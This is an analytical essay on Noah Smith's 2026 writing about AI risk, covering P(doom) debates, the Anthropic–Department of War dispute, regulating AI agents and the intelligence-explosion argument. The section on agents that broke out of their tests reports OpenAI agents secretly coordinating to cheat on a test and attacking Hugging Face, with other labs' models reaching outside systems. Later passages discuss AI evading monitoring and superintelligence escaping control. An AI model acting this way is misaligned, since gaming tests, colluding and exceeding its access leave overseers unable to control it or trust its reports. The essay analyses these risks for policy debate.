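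The other reason was that misbehavior warns people. Smith's greatest fear had always been that AI would become able to destroy humanity in one blow before anyone understood the danger. He thinks people don't grasp a large danger until a small version of it has happened. Chemists could easily have calculated how powerful a fertilizer bomb would be, but he said governments didn't act until Timothy McVeigh used one in Oklahoma City in 1995 and killed 168 people. An agent that goes rogue and does a little damage could similarly warn AI companies and whoever decides how fast agents may develop.

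This is consistent. If misbehavior lowers Smith's estimate, a long run of good behavior should raise it, as it had over the winter. Shapira can also reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same incidents. He expects superintelligence to kill people against its makers' wishes, so he sees every disobedient agent as evidence that the makers don't know how to control what they build.

The argument is weak because people are likely to draw the wrong lesson from the warning. If an agent ignores its instructions and deletes a company's files, its developer will try to make the next one more obedient, which Smith thinks would make it more dangerous. A warning about what he fears most would have to come from an agent that carried out an attack exactly as its user asked, and people would learn the right lesson only if the attack was small enough to survive.

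The fertilizer example is also less encouraging than Smith suggested. He said the FBI would knock down his door if he tried to buy a large amount of potassium nitrate online. McVeigh used ammonium nitrate, and Congress did not order federal controls on its sale until 2007, twelve years after the bombing. The Department of Homeland Security still had not finished the rules a decade later. Covid was a much larger warning about viruses, yet the US government cut its health staff within a few years.

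Smith's idea was partly tested that summer, when a group of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a task, as he recounted in *Roundup #87* (2026).

### How to frighten a policymaker

The interview became heated when Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved credit for seeing in 2023 that LLMs were progress toward agents. "No, not at all," said Smith, who thought less of him for it. He accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom's followers of fixating on superintelligence and ignoring every other threat, which he said had made it much harder to convince officials that anything was wrong. He even said that Yudkowsky's work had raised P(doom).

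Smith insisted that he would say the same if Yudkowsky were completely right about the danger. He thought politicians do not take drastic action over something that has never happened, and that the more clearly someone explains that a machine god will kill everyone, the less politicians will do. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, people had spent years telling the government that terrorists might fly planes into buildings, and nobody did anything. Smith told Shapira to decide which policy he wanted, then look for whatever would persuade officials to adopt it. He recommended starting with bioterrorism by AI agents like those already on the market, because anyone who couldn't frighten an official with that would have no hope of doing so with superintelligence.

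Shapira answered that he couldn't expect good policy while nearly everyone's P(doom) was far too low, so he was trying to raise it. He also said that some people in Washington support MIRI's message and that others do so privately. Smith's impression carries some weight because he talks to people there and Shapira mostly doesn't. But officials may well tell an economist what they think he wants to hear about Yudkowsky.

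His historical rule is too strong. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978 because chemists had predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole. American health authorities set rules for experiments with recombinant DNA in 1976, before any accident. Both measures cost far less than halting AI would, so he may still be right that a very costly policy needs a visible disaster. In September, though, Smith himself reported that politicians were calling for federal regulation after a researcher's warning about superintelligence spread far beyond the industry.

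Leading with bioterrorism is also difficult because frightened officials would probably adopt policies against bioterrorism. They might require companies to screen DNA orders, or forbid the release of models that anyone can download. These policies would address Smith's main fear well, but they would leave OpenAI and Anthropic free to build a superintelligence behind closed doors, which Shapira wants to prevent. His side may eventually have to explain its real concern, because a policy that would stop superintelligence is hard to justify by any other danger.

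Smith said that the difference between his 10 percent and Shapira's 50 percent had no practical importance, because both were high enough to justify drastic action. But he said it was "beyond me" whether the right action was a pause in AI development or something else. He and Shapira agreed mainly that people weren't scared enough. Smith said that a couple of years earlier he would have thought people were about as scared as they should be.

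Nine days later he made the same criticism of the companies. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagined a salesman offering a microwave that will leave its owners unable to work and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. The low estimate is from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the high one is from Amodei. Smith gave two reasons why anyone would build such a thing. One is the hope that AI will conquer aging, which could tempt a selfish person to accept a 25 percent risk of dying within a decade, since otherwise they are certain to die eventually. The more important reason, he thought, was the belief that somebody worse, such as Musk or the Chinese Communist Party, would build it first. He wrote that many researchers in San Francisco would like to slow down, but that such a large industry could not coordinate a voluntary pause, which left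 regulation. He considered the companies' warnings of extinction sincere, and less foolish than telling customers that they will become economically useless. But he thought people would dismiss a danger they knew from *Terminator* as fiction, so the companies should talk about terrorists using AI agents instead.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Smith had already tried to explain what an AI agent is in terms that officials understand. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published on Noahpinion earlier in March, begins with a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic's contracts had never covered the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The department now insisted on "any lawful use" of the models.

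Amodei refused, in a statement that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes at length. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, which AI could assemble into a complete picture of anyone's life. He also said today's AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out for the future and thought they might prove critical for national defense.

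At the end of February the administration stopped working with Anthropic and declared it a "supply chain risk", a label that, according to Amodei, no American company had ever received. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of War the same day. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order would have cut the company off from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centers it relies on. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thought the law gave Hegseth power only over work under government contracts. The two sides were talking again when Smith wrote, about a week later.

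Smith called the administration lawless and Amodei a personal friend, but he took the state's side on the principle. He argued that a state can make laws and protect its people only if nobody in its territory can defeat it by force. People in the industry, including Amodei, expect the best AI to become as powerful as a nuclear weapon. No state lets a company own nuclear weapons, so Smith concluded that none will let a company keep full control of such an AI. If the United States did, and the AI stayed obedient, whoever ran the winning company would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies succeeded, their heads would rule as warlords, "each with their own private, enslaved god". He wrote that AI companies could only submit to the nation-state or try to overthrow it, and he advised them to submit.

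Thompson had made most of this argument a few days earlier. He wrote that the United States could not tolerate an independent power that might one day rival its military. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took him at his word.

This is persuasive as a prediction, because governments have never left a decisive weapon in private hands for long and are unlikely to do so with AI. It fits the dispute much less well. Anthropic had no army and was not threatening to use force. It declined to supply two services, and the department found another supplier the same day.

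Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who had worked in the Trump White House, agreed that the military probably shouldn't accept such terms from a company. In the passages Smith quotes, Ball says the rational response was to cancel the contract. By threatening to ruin the company, the government signaled to every other business that it must trade on the government's terms or not at all. Most states keep their monopoly on force without punishing people who won't sell to them.

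Smith also suspected that Anthropic was motivated by a fear that the military would accidentally teach AI to see people as enemies, as happens to the military computer Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He presented this as intuition from talking to employees, and Amodei's statement does not mention such a fear.

### Guns, tanks and cars

In the second half of the post, Smith dropped the assumption that AI will become a god. He thought it had made little sense to call AI a weapon until agents allowed it to act as well as talk. Besides the angry teenager and his virus, he imagined agents that crash cars, turn industrial robots on the people near them or send military units fake messages that they are under attack. He argued that agents were already more powerful than guns or soon would be, and that companies had made them available to the whole population with hardly any safeguards beyond the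 companies' own.

He then asked why governments don't treat agents like guns or tanks. One possible answer is that agents are more like cars, which can kill a crowd but are too useful to restrict so severely. Smith accepted that keeping ordinary people away from agents would mean losing a lot of productivity, but he suspected that the real reason was that nobody had yet used an agent to commit an atrocity. He thought it "extremely likely" that someone would, because people eventually use every technology to do harm, and he feared that agents would be so capable by then that the first attack would be enormous.

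Comparing AI agents to weapons doesn't settle what a government should do. Americans own several hundred million guns, and Smith presumably wants superviruses controlled more strictly than guns are. He gives a tank with a working main gun as an example of something citizens can't own, but in much of the country they can if they register the gun with the federal government and pay a tax. Cars may be the better model. Drivers need a license, each car has an identification number, and manufacturers have to meet safety standards, but almost everyone can have a car. Similar rules for agents might require companies to know who their users are and keep records of what the most capable agents do.

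Such rules would work much better for models that a company runs in its own data centers than for models that people can download and copy. In Smith's August story the teenager uses a jailbroken Chinese model that is some way behind the best, so requiring a license to use Claude would not have stopped him. One of Smith's readers asked how any regulation could stop the teenager and preserve the gains in productivity. The reader said they had thought about this for a year without finding a good answer, and Smith's post doesn't offer one either.

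### The case against treating AI as a weapon

Several readers who commented on Noahpinion objected that AI isn't a weapon. One wrote that phones contain chips that could guide a missile, yet nobody regulates phones as weapons. Even after the September 11 attacks, anyone with enough money can still buy an airplane big enough to destroy a building. Narayanan and Kapoor make the general case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* by grouping AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a separate species.

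Smith answered that if he could tell an agent to make a gas plant explode, "it's a weapon, period". He has a point, since electricity, unlike an agent, can't find a gas plant, study its controls and plan an attack. But an agent that can do this can also find the fault that would have made the plant explode by accident. Regulation should depend on how much damage one person can do with an agent and whether there is a better place to stop them, and calling the agent a weapon doesn't help answer either question.

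The same reader thought it would be better for governments to control the laboratories that make viruses. Information about how to build a nuclear bomb is easy to find, but governments prevent private bombs by controlling the uranium and the equipment. For power stations and gas plants, the reader suggested mechanical limits that no command can override, or a rule that two separate AI models must approve any dangerous instruction, much as a nuclear submarine needs two keys to launch a missile. An immunologist added that a deadly virus would need a laboratory of the highest security level, with human staff under tight government control.

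This is the strongest reply to Smith because it would work whichever model the attacker used, including a downloaded one, and would leave everyone else free to use agents. It depends on controls that were partly missing in March 2026. American law did not require companies to check orders for DNA, and Smith's teenager looks for a careless laboratory abroad. Attacks on computers are also harder to stop this way, because the owners of millions of possible targets would all have to protect their machines. The proposals are compatible, however, and a government worried about viruses could start with the laboratories while it worked out what to do about agents.

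Thompson goes further and argues that the best defense against AI is more AI, and that widely available models therefore make people safer. That may be true of software, where a defender can use an agent to find and repair a flaw before an attacker exploits it. The argument is much less convincing for biological viruses, because nobody can repair the human body that way.

Handing control to the state is also dangerous. One reader noted that a Democratic president could use the precedent to declare Musk's company SpaceX a supply chain risk. Another called it madness to think that an elected government can ignore the law. Smith replied that he would prefer not to live under gangsters but that there were "broader, deeper truths about society". A reader answered that if the state's monopoly on force matters more than its own laws, "we've already lost". Smith confuses the claim that no state will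 give up its monopoly on force, which may well be true, with the claim that a state may use that monopoly however it likes. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and a good deal of constitutional law exists to prevent states from using force that way.

The emperor problem also remains after the transfer. If a company head who commanded an obedient superintelligence would rule the Earth, so would a president who did. Smith and Thompson answer that voters can remove a president. But elections protect people partly because a president who refused to leave office would need help from soldiers and officials, many of whom would refuse, whereas machines that always obey would carry out the president's orders. Smith was glad that a disobedient AI might behave like Petrov when a terrorist gave it orders, and a willingness to disobey would also be valuable in an army.

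Thompson himself had "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance and wanted Congress to address it with new laws. This would be a third option besides overthrowing the state and submitting to whoever runs it, since such laws could bind both the company and the department. One reader understood Amodei's two exceptions as a temporary measure until Congress acted. The exceptions were a weak measure, given how quickly the department replaced Anthropic with OpenAI.

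## September to November 2026: public alarm and the intelligence explosion

In March Smith complained that people weren't scared enough of AI. Six months later a researcher's warning about superintelligence spread around the world, and the heads of several leading AI companies supported a slowdown. Smith wrote about the alarm on 14 September and 20 November. He took it seriously but thought it still needed to reach two more groups. He also came to doubt that an intelligence explosion was the right thing to discuss.

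### Agents that broke out of their tests

That summer OpenAI disclosed that, during tests, its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI presented the details in August at Black Hat, a security conference. Schneier (2026) called the attack "really impressive cyberoffense work" in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI’s Cyberattack on Hugging Face*. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had got into outside companies' systems during tests.

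METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their report in late August. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that when she joined the investigation, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had started several others. In fact, 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate and formed large teams to cheat. About 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face.

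These agents fit badly into Smith's distinction between an obedient genie and a god with aims of its own. They were trying to do well on a test OpenAI had set, but nobody had asked them to contact one another or attack a company. In the spring, Smith had been struck by how rarely agents strayed from what people told them to do. The attack shows that an agent can pursue the goal it was given and still do things its makers would never have allowed. This is much of what people mean when they warn about instrumental convergence, since access to other people's computers helps with many different goals.

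The attack also weakens Smith's reassurance from February that people could call in a second AI if the first went rogue, as long as the AIs didn't collude. The agents all came from OpenAI, so we can't conclude that rival companies' models would collude. But these agents cooperated without being told to, even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them.

Smith described the attack in his news roundup and referred to it in September as a possible cause of the public alarm, but he does not seem to have given it a post of its own. On 28 August, two days after the investigators published their report, he wrote that cyberattacks were "a pinprick" compared with a pandemic that could end civilization. By December, he and Naam were arguing that the wave of cyberattacks showed there was no shortage of people willing to tell AI to create deadly pathogens. This doesn't follow, because most criminals who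 break into computers want money or information and would gain nothing from a plague that might kill them too.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Smith reproduced the announcement in his post six days later, when it had 170 million views. He also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

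Smith wasn't sure why this resignation drew so much attention, since several people had left AI companies with similar warnings. Besides Hinton, he named Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic earlier in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also thought the argument was familiar and counted at least four earlier warnings by more senior people. He thought this one differed in how far Coxon's message spread and in the political situation.

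Smith suggested a few possible explanations for the public alarm: AI had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics, the Hugging Face attack was recent, and AI had become so obviously smarter that people throughout society were getting worried. Politicians responded within days. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it. President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown.

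### Whether the small disaster worked as a warning

Smith had argued in the spring that people need to see a small disaster before they take a large one seriously. The response to the break-ins partly supports him. Dario Amodei, an influential figure in the industry, cited the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) also describes the attack as the most notable of the incidents that preceded the alarm.

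But the timing suggests that the attack alone was not enough to cause the political reaction. OpenAI had presented the details weeks before Coxon resigned, and the investigators' report had been out for almost two weeks. The reaction came only when someone who had worked on the technology said publicly that he was frightened. The mathematical result became public at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from the attack's.

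After the agents at OpenAI did something their makers didn't want, people also naturally worried about losing control of more powerful ones. But that lesson was of limited use against Smith's main fear, an agent that obeys a murderous user. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily cover the model in his August story, because it is behind the best models of its time.

There were signs that the warning might not last, either. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described a sudden social media campaign that accused people who warn about AI of spreading propaganda for political groups or big companies. Johnston thought industry insiders were helping to promote the campaign, and wrote that its arguments had gained influence with several politicians and the White House. He acknowledged that groups warning about AI also have a lot of money and deserve skepticism. If a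 small disaster produces lobbies both for and against regulation, the outcome depends partly on which is stronger.

Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A more capable AI might be better at hiding what it has done, which is one reason to take that possibility seriously. Even in this case, Cotra misunderstood the scale of the attack after reading OpenAI's first statement. A small incident can serve as a warning to society only if someone investigates it properly and publishes what they find.

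### The proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei published his response, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. He had become convinced that spending more on safety was not enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to Smith, he called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested ways to enforce it across AI companies. Amodei was concerned about the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that AI might soon improve itself without human help, which the industry calls *recursive self-improvement*. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, quickly agreed with him.

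The slowdown would have to be coordinated because a company that slowed down alone would lose its lead. Decker (2026) makes this argument in *Three Points About AI Safety* against people who want the leading companies to stop immediately, whatever their rivals do. Precautions such as monitoring a model during training or delaying a risky step cost money and take time. Decker thinks a company can take them only if it is ahead, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks.

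A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. If the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its rival's speed, the rival catches up after

*L* / (1 − *s*)

months. A leader six months ahead that moves at half speed would lose its lead in a year. The estimate is a little pessimistic, since companies that are behind learn a good deal by copying the leader and would probably slow down as well. But a slowdown that left out a strong competitor could not last many years without giving up the lead.

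Nearly three months later, the plan still needed laws to support it. On 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Amodei had published a second essay, listing five things AI legislation should include and describing steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. OpenAI had released another frontier model in the meantime.

### Skeptics and China

In his September post, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith wrote that somebody had to make both skeptics and China "properly scared". Scaring skeptics is in keeping with his advice to Shapira that people who want a policy should look for whatever will persuade officials. Scaring China addresses the weakness in any slowdown that only American companies observe.

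Public statements suggest that Smith was right about China. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared American company leaders' essays on AI risk with public writing from China, and concluded that nobody there was writing similar essays. In his view, China's top leaders noted the risks and the country kept releasing products. Chinese researchers may still be afraid but have reasons to avoid criticizing national policy in public.

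American warnings may also sound different to people abroad. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology, interprets the American debate as a struggle over who gets to define danger and write the rules. On that reading, Amodei's request for a slowdown looks like a leading company's attempt to control its industry. Chinese officials would be hard to frighten with statements from Americans they think have something to gain. Evidence that their own scientists could check would probably work better.

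Fear could make an agreement possible because it changes what each country wants. If the first to build superintelligence only gains power over the other, each has a reason to race whatever the other does. If both believe that superintelligence would probably kill the winner, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too. Each would still need inspections to check that the other had stopped.

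Engineered viruses are an easier subject for diplomacy. A plague designed with a Chinese model, like the one in Smith's August story, would kill people in China, so the Chinese government has a reason to make such models harder to misuse even if the United States does nothing. But this danger, which is Smith's main fear, is a less direct argument for slowing the most advanced research.

People doubted the warnings for different reasons, and fear would not overcome all their doubts. Some thought companies were exaggerating the danger to impress customers, distract from other problems or obtain rules that would keep out competitors. Alexander replied that AI experts outside the companies were just as worried, and that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. These are good arguments against a plot, but someone who distrusts Amodei is unlikely to trust him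 more because he sounds more alarmed.

Others accepted there was something to fear but objected to the tone. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but described the ten days after the resignation as "absurd and irresponsible". Biologists such as Claus Wilke had specific reasons for thinking a supervirus would be extremely hard to make. Sam Rodriques, whose comments Smith and Naam reproduced in December, thought people were wrong to talk about AI-engineered bioweapons as "the literal end of the world" and that the benefits of AI for medicine would be much larger. Smith needs to give people like these better evidence about biology rather than more frightening stories.

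Smith was also oddly placed to make skeptics fear what Coxon described. In March, when he last gave a figure, he still put the risk of extinction from a superintelligence with its own aims at about 0.1 percent. In September he reported that many AI researchers considered the danger much greater, and said only that they "may or may not be right". Wanting everyone to be more afraid was consistent with his March estimate, as long as he meant that they should fear what people might do with AI.

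### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea, and Smith knew it well from Vernor Vinge's novels. On 27 September, after a long private debate with Ramez Naam, Smith published Naam's guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which argued that no intelligence explosion was imminent. Naam (2026) agreed that AI was already helping to improve itself and expected very fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

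One of his reasons was that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process, as OpenAI's own data showed. Another was diminishing returns. If each generation of AI did all the research on its successor and worked twice as fast as the generation before, the pace of progress would depend on how much more research each new generation required. If each required three times as much as the last, it would take one and a half times as long to arrive, so progress would slow down even though AI did all the research. If each required only one and a half times as much, it would arrive in three-quarters of the time, and starting from a gap of one year, an unlimited number of generations would in theory fit into four years.

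A simple formula shows what Naam's estimate would mean. Let *r* be the extra progress that one unit of progress causes by speeding up research. That extra progress causes some more in turn, so the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than one. At one or above, the total has no limit. If the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that point, *r* is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Feedback then adds only about 11 to 25 percent to the progress people would have made without it.

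Naam added that companies would need exponentially more computing power and money to keep up the pace, and that he saw no sign of acceleration. He warned that he might be wrong, because forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. In a second guest post, he argued that large groups of AI agents were less effective than many people believed.

### What changed by November

In early November, METR published its report on the acceleration at Anthropic, so by the time Smith returned to the subject, Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating had become hard to defend. Even the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, accepted that progress had sped up. According to Smith's summary of their work, they found that each unit of progress required more research spending than the one before, and that ideas in AI research were probably getting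 harder to find.

METR's findings also suggest a stronger loop than Naam estimated. Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speedup from them, which gives an *r* of about 0.41 in the simple formula. The loop would therefore need to be about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself. The comparison is rough, since METR studied one company and Naam used a more detailed model. But it suggests a much smaller gap than Naam's estimate did, and better AI models might close it.

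Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought they would. In an essay that Smith quoted, Patel pointed out that models had gone from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 88 hours. He expected similar progress in AI research because computers can check its results too, and because AI combines persistence with knowledge of many fields. He added that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed.

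The speed helps less if people still have to do part of the work. If AI does 90 percent of a research project at ten times human speed and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes about 5.3 times as fast, and the human work takes up more than half of the total time. Checking results can also be slow. A computer can verify a mathematical proof quickly, but researchers may need a long and expensive training run to find out whether a new method works on a large model.

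In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepted some of what skeptics say about current AI. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he thought it naive to look at GPT-6 and expect it to automate all office work. He still expected superintelligence by 2030.

### Why Smith thought it was the wrong question

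Smith was "agnostic" about Naam's conclusion. In his introduction to the guest post, he wrote that people would have to wait and see. He didn't know how much the answer mattered in practice, because AI was improving so fast that he expected it to be far better than humans at most or all things before long either way. He thought the AI of 2040 would look godlike "whether or not it explodes into an actual god in 2027".

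Almost every conversation about AI safety that Smith heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether people should slow AI down to prevent it. By 20 November he had become "increasingly skeptical" that this was the right discussion. In the title of his post, he asked whether an intelligence explosion really mattered.

The doubt is easy to understand given his fear of engineered viruses. The August story doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because the teenager's model improves at an ordinary rate until 2029 and doesn't need to be a superintelligence. If a government had prevented AI from improving itself but allowed human researchers to keep working, the same model might still have arrived a few years later. Someone who thinks an engineered virus is the most likely way for civilization to end would rather discuss laboratories, vaccines and safeguards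 than an intelligence explosion.

However, a sudden explosion would give researchers too little time to solve alignment. Suppose they need another eight years to learn how to align a superintelligence. They would have time to finish and correct some mistakes if AI became godlike only by 2040, but only about a year if it did so in 2027. The AI may be equally powerful in both cases, but in 2027 people would be much less likely to know how to make it do what they intend. AI could help with the research, though people would then have to trust systems they had not yet learned to align.

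In December 2025, Smith argued that a superintelligence would leave people alone whether or not anyone had aligned it. If so, it matters less whether alignment research gets one year or fourteen. His willingness to set aside the intelligence explosion makes most sense given that belief. Someone who thinks the belief is mistaken has good reason to care how much time the research gets.

Speed also matters for Smith's main concern. If biological defenses take ten years to build and an intelligence explosion happens in 2027, people would face far more capable AI for nine of those years. Slower progress would give them more time to install air filters and screen DNA orders, so slowing frontier AI development might be worthwhile even to someone who never thinks about superintelligence. It would help much less if companies elsewhere kept releasing models that anyone could download.

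### People who put the explosion first

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, was much more worried about an intelligence explosion than Smith. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year unless there is a slowdown. Christiano thinks companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during the explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

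Christiano does not believe that any single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will work out a solution during the explosion. If his estimate of the timing is even roughly right, Smith's priorities are dangerous, because people would spend the year on the smaller problem and most of the defenses against viruses still wouldn't be ready. But his one-in-three estimate is a personal judgment about an event with no precedent, and it leaves a two-in-three chance that the explosion doesn't happen that soon, which would give Smith's teenager plenty of time to act.

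*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the case for imminent superintelligence into claims that AI will recursively improve itself, become far more capable than people, and rapidly transform the world. Each claim concerns both the direction of change and its speed. This distinction helps locate the disagreement. Smith agreed about the direction, since he expected godlike AI by 2040, but was unsure about the speed. Christiano's warning depends much more on the speed, because rapid change would leave so little time to find a way to control AI.

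### Skeptics who disagree with Smith too

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist skeptical of predictions of an intelligence explosion, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Smith about what deserves attention. Commenting on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does, Narayanan argued that automating tasks is very different from automating the whole research process. When companies began letting AI write nearly all their code, they still needed engineers, and the benefit to software users remained unclear. He expects humans to keep doing the work between well-defined tasks, deciding what is worth doing and how the parts fit together.

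Narayanan welcomes this limit on speed because it gives people opportunities to check what AI is doing. He thinks letting AI build its successor without any human involvement would endanger that control, and that this process may be a better target for regulation than superintelligence or particular harms. So someone can doubt that an intelligence explosion is near and still think it sensible to prevent the conditions for it. His proposal is also narrower than a general slowdown, since companies could keep improving their models as long as people remained involved. It faces the difficulty Smith described in February, when he expected competition to push people out of the loop wherever possible. A law requiring human involvement would have to ensure that people did more than press a button.

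Decker is more dismissive of the immediate danger. He wrote in November that for at least three years AI would have no realistic way to kill everyone. But the disaster he considers most likely after that partly resembles Smith's. He imagines an AI that behaves like a cancer and evades monitoring long enough to cause harm, perhaps with biological weapons or by convincing governments that they are under nuclear attack. Better protection against engineered viruses would help in both cases, but preventing Decker's scenario also requires reliable monitoring of the AI, because no human user has to intend the attack.

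### Smith's estimate and priorities by December

Smith's estimate of the risk did not clearly change after the spring. Taken literally, his August figure implies a slightly higher total than his March figure, because it covers only bioterrorism, not accidents or other attacks, but both figures were too rough for a small difference to mean anything. By his reasoning in March, the summer's disobedient agents should have lowered his estimate a little, but the August figure shows no such reduction.

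He also seems to have kept his belief in coexistence through the autumn. In August he wrote that he was "fairly calm about most AI risks" and that the supervirus was the first apocalypse he had ever found plausible, which suggests he did not expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. He criticized prominent people in AI safety for trying to prevent superintelligence from existing instead of studying the specific ways it might kill people. In December, after three months of public argument about self-improving machines, he still considered AI biosecurity the most pressing issue facing humanity.
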